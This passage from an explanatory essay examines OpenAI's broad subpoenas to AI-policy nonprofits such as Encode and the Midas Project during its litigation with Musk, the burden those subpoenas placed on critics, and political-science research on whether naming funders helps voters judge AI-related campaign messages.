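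OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the subpoenas were meant to show who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon added that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. He also said that subpoenas are routine and that lawyers ask for "all" documents expecting to negotiate.

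Some of this is reasonable. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, and even Michael Page, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, accepts that this claim entitled it to relevant evidence from outsiders. It also made sense to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk, because he had given it $10 million in 2015. But Page notes that three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case. They had criticized the restructuring, as Encode had. OpenAI's evidence of a connection to Musk could be very thin. It suspected one group partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which the elderly owners had named after the street.

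OpenAI's requests about SB 53 are the hardest to defend because they could have shown the company which legislators and former employees had been talking to the sponsors of a bill to regulate it. A narrower question about Musk would have served OpenAI's stated purpose.

Encode denied receiving any funding from Musk, objected to OpenAI's requests and handed over nothing. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, said he would have answered a question about Musk with "man I wish". His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for.

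The court also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's search. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further discovery about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and Meta's possible part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That order did not decide whether the nonprofits had to name their donors. By October Kwon was saying that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. OpenAI won without the information in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

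The dispute still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston says every insurer he approached refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one because of the dispute. A critic with less help might have given up or kept quiet, which is the harm the NAACP ruling was meant to prevent.

Anyone could partly answer O'Leary's question about competitors without seeing private emails, because Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports Encode through a fund that publishes its grants. If a full list of Encode's large donors had been public, OpenAI would have had an answer to its legitimate question, and the rest of its demands would have been harder to excuse.

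OpenAI tried a better route with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had supported the bill that threatened OpenAI's restructuring. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI complained to California's political ethics regulator that the coalition had broken state lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk. This route is better because a regulator can examine a donor list without giving a company its critics' correspondence.

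### Whether naming funders helps voters

Disclosure is more valuable if it changes how people judge a message. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in a survey experiment that people may discount an outside group's attack advertisement once they know more about the financial interests behind it. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, compared attacks by candidates with attacks by unfamiliar groups. The groups' attacks were more persuasive, but naming the groups' donors reduced that advantage.

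These experiments measured reactions to the messenger. A voter who distrusts an advertisement because a billionaire paid for it may be rejecting a true claim. Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994) comes closer to testing whether knowing who backs a policy helps people judge it. Lupia surveyed 339 Californians who had just voted on five competing measures on car insurance. Those who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters. Because this was a survey, people who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in other ways too.

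The shortcut worked because voters could guess what insurers wanted, but it would work much less well for AI. In the Manhattan primary, "paid for by people from the AI industry" would have accurately described much of the advertising both for and against Bores. So voters would also have needed to know that one side's donors wanted a light national framework and the other's wanted to keep state safety laws. Researchers could test this by showing people the same advertisement with no label, with the donors' names, or with the donors' names and their position on a particular bill. They could check which group most often picked the candidate whose AI policy matched their own views.
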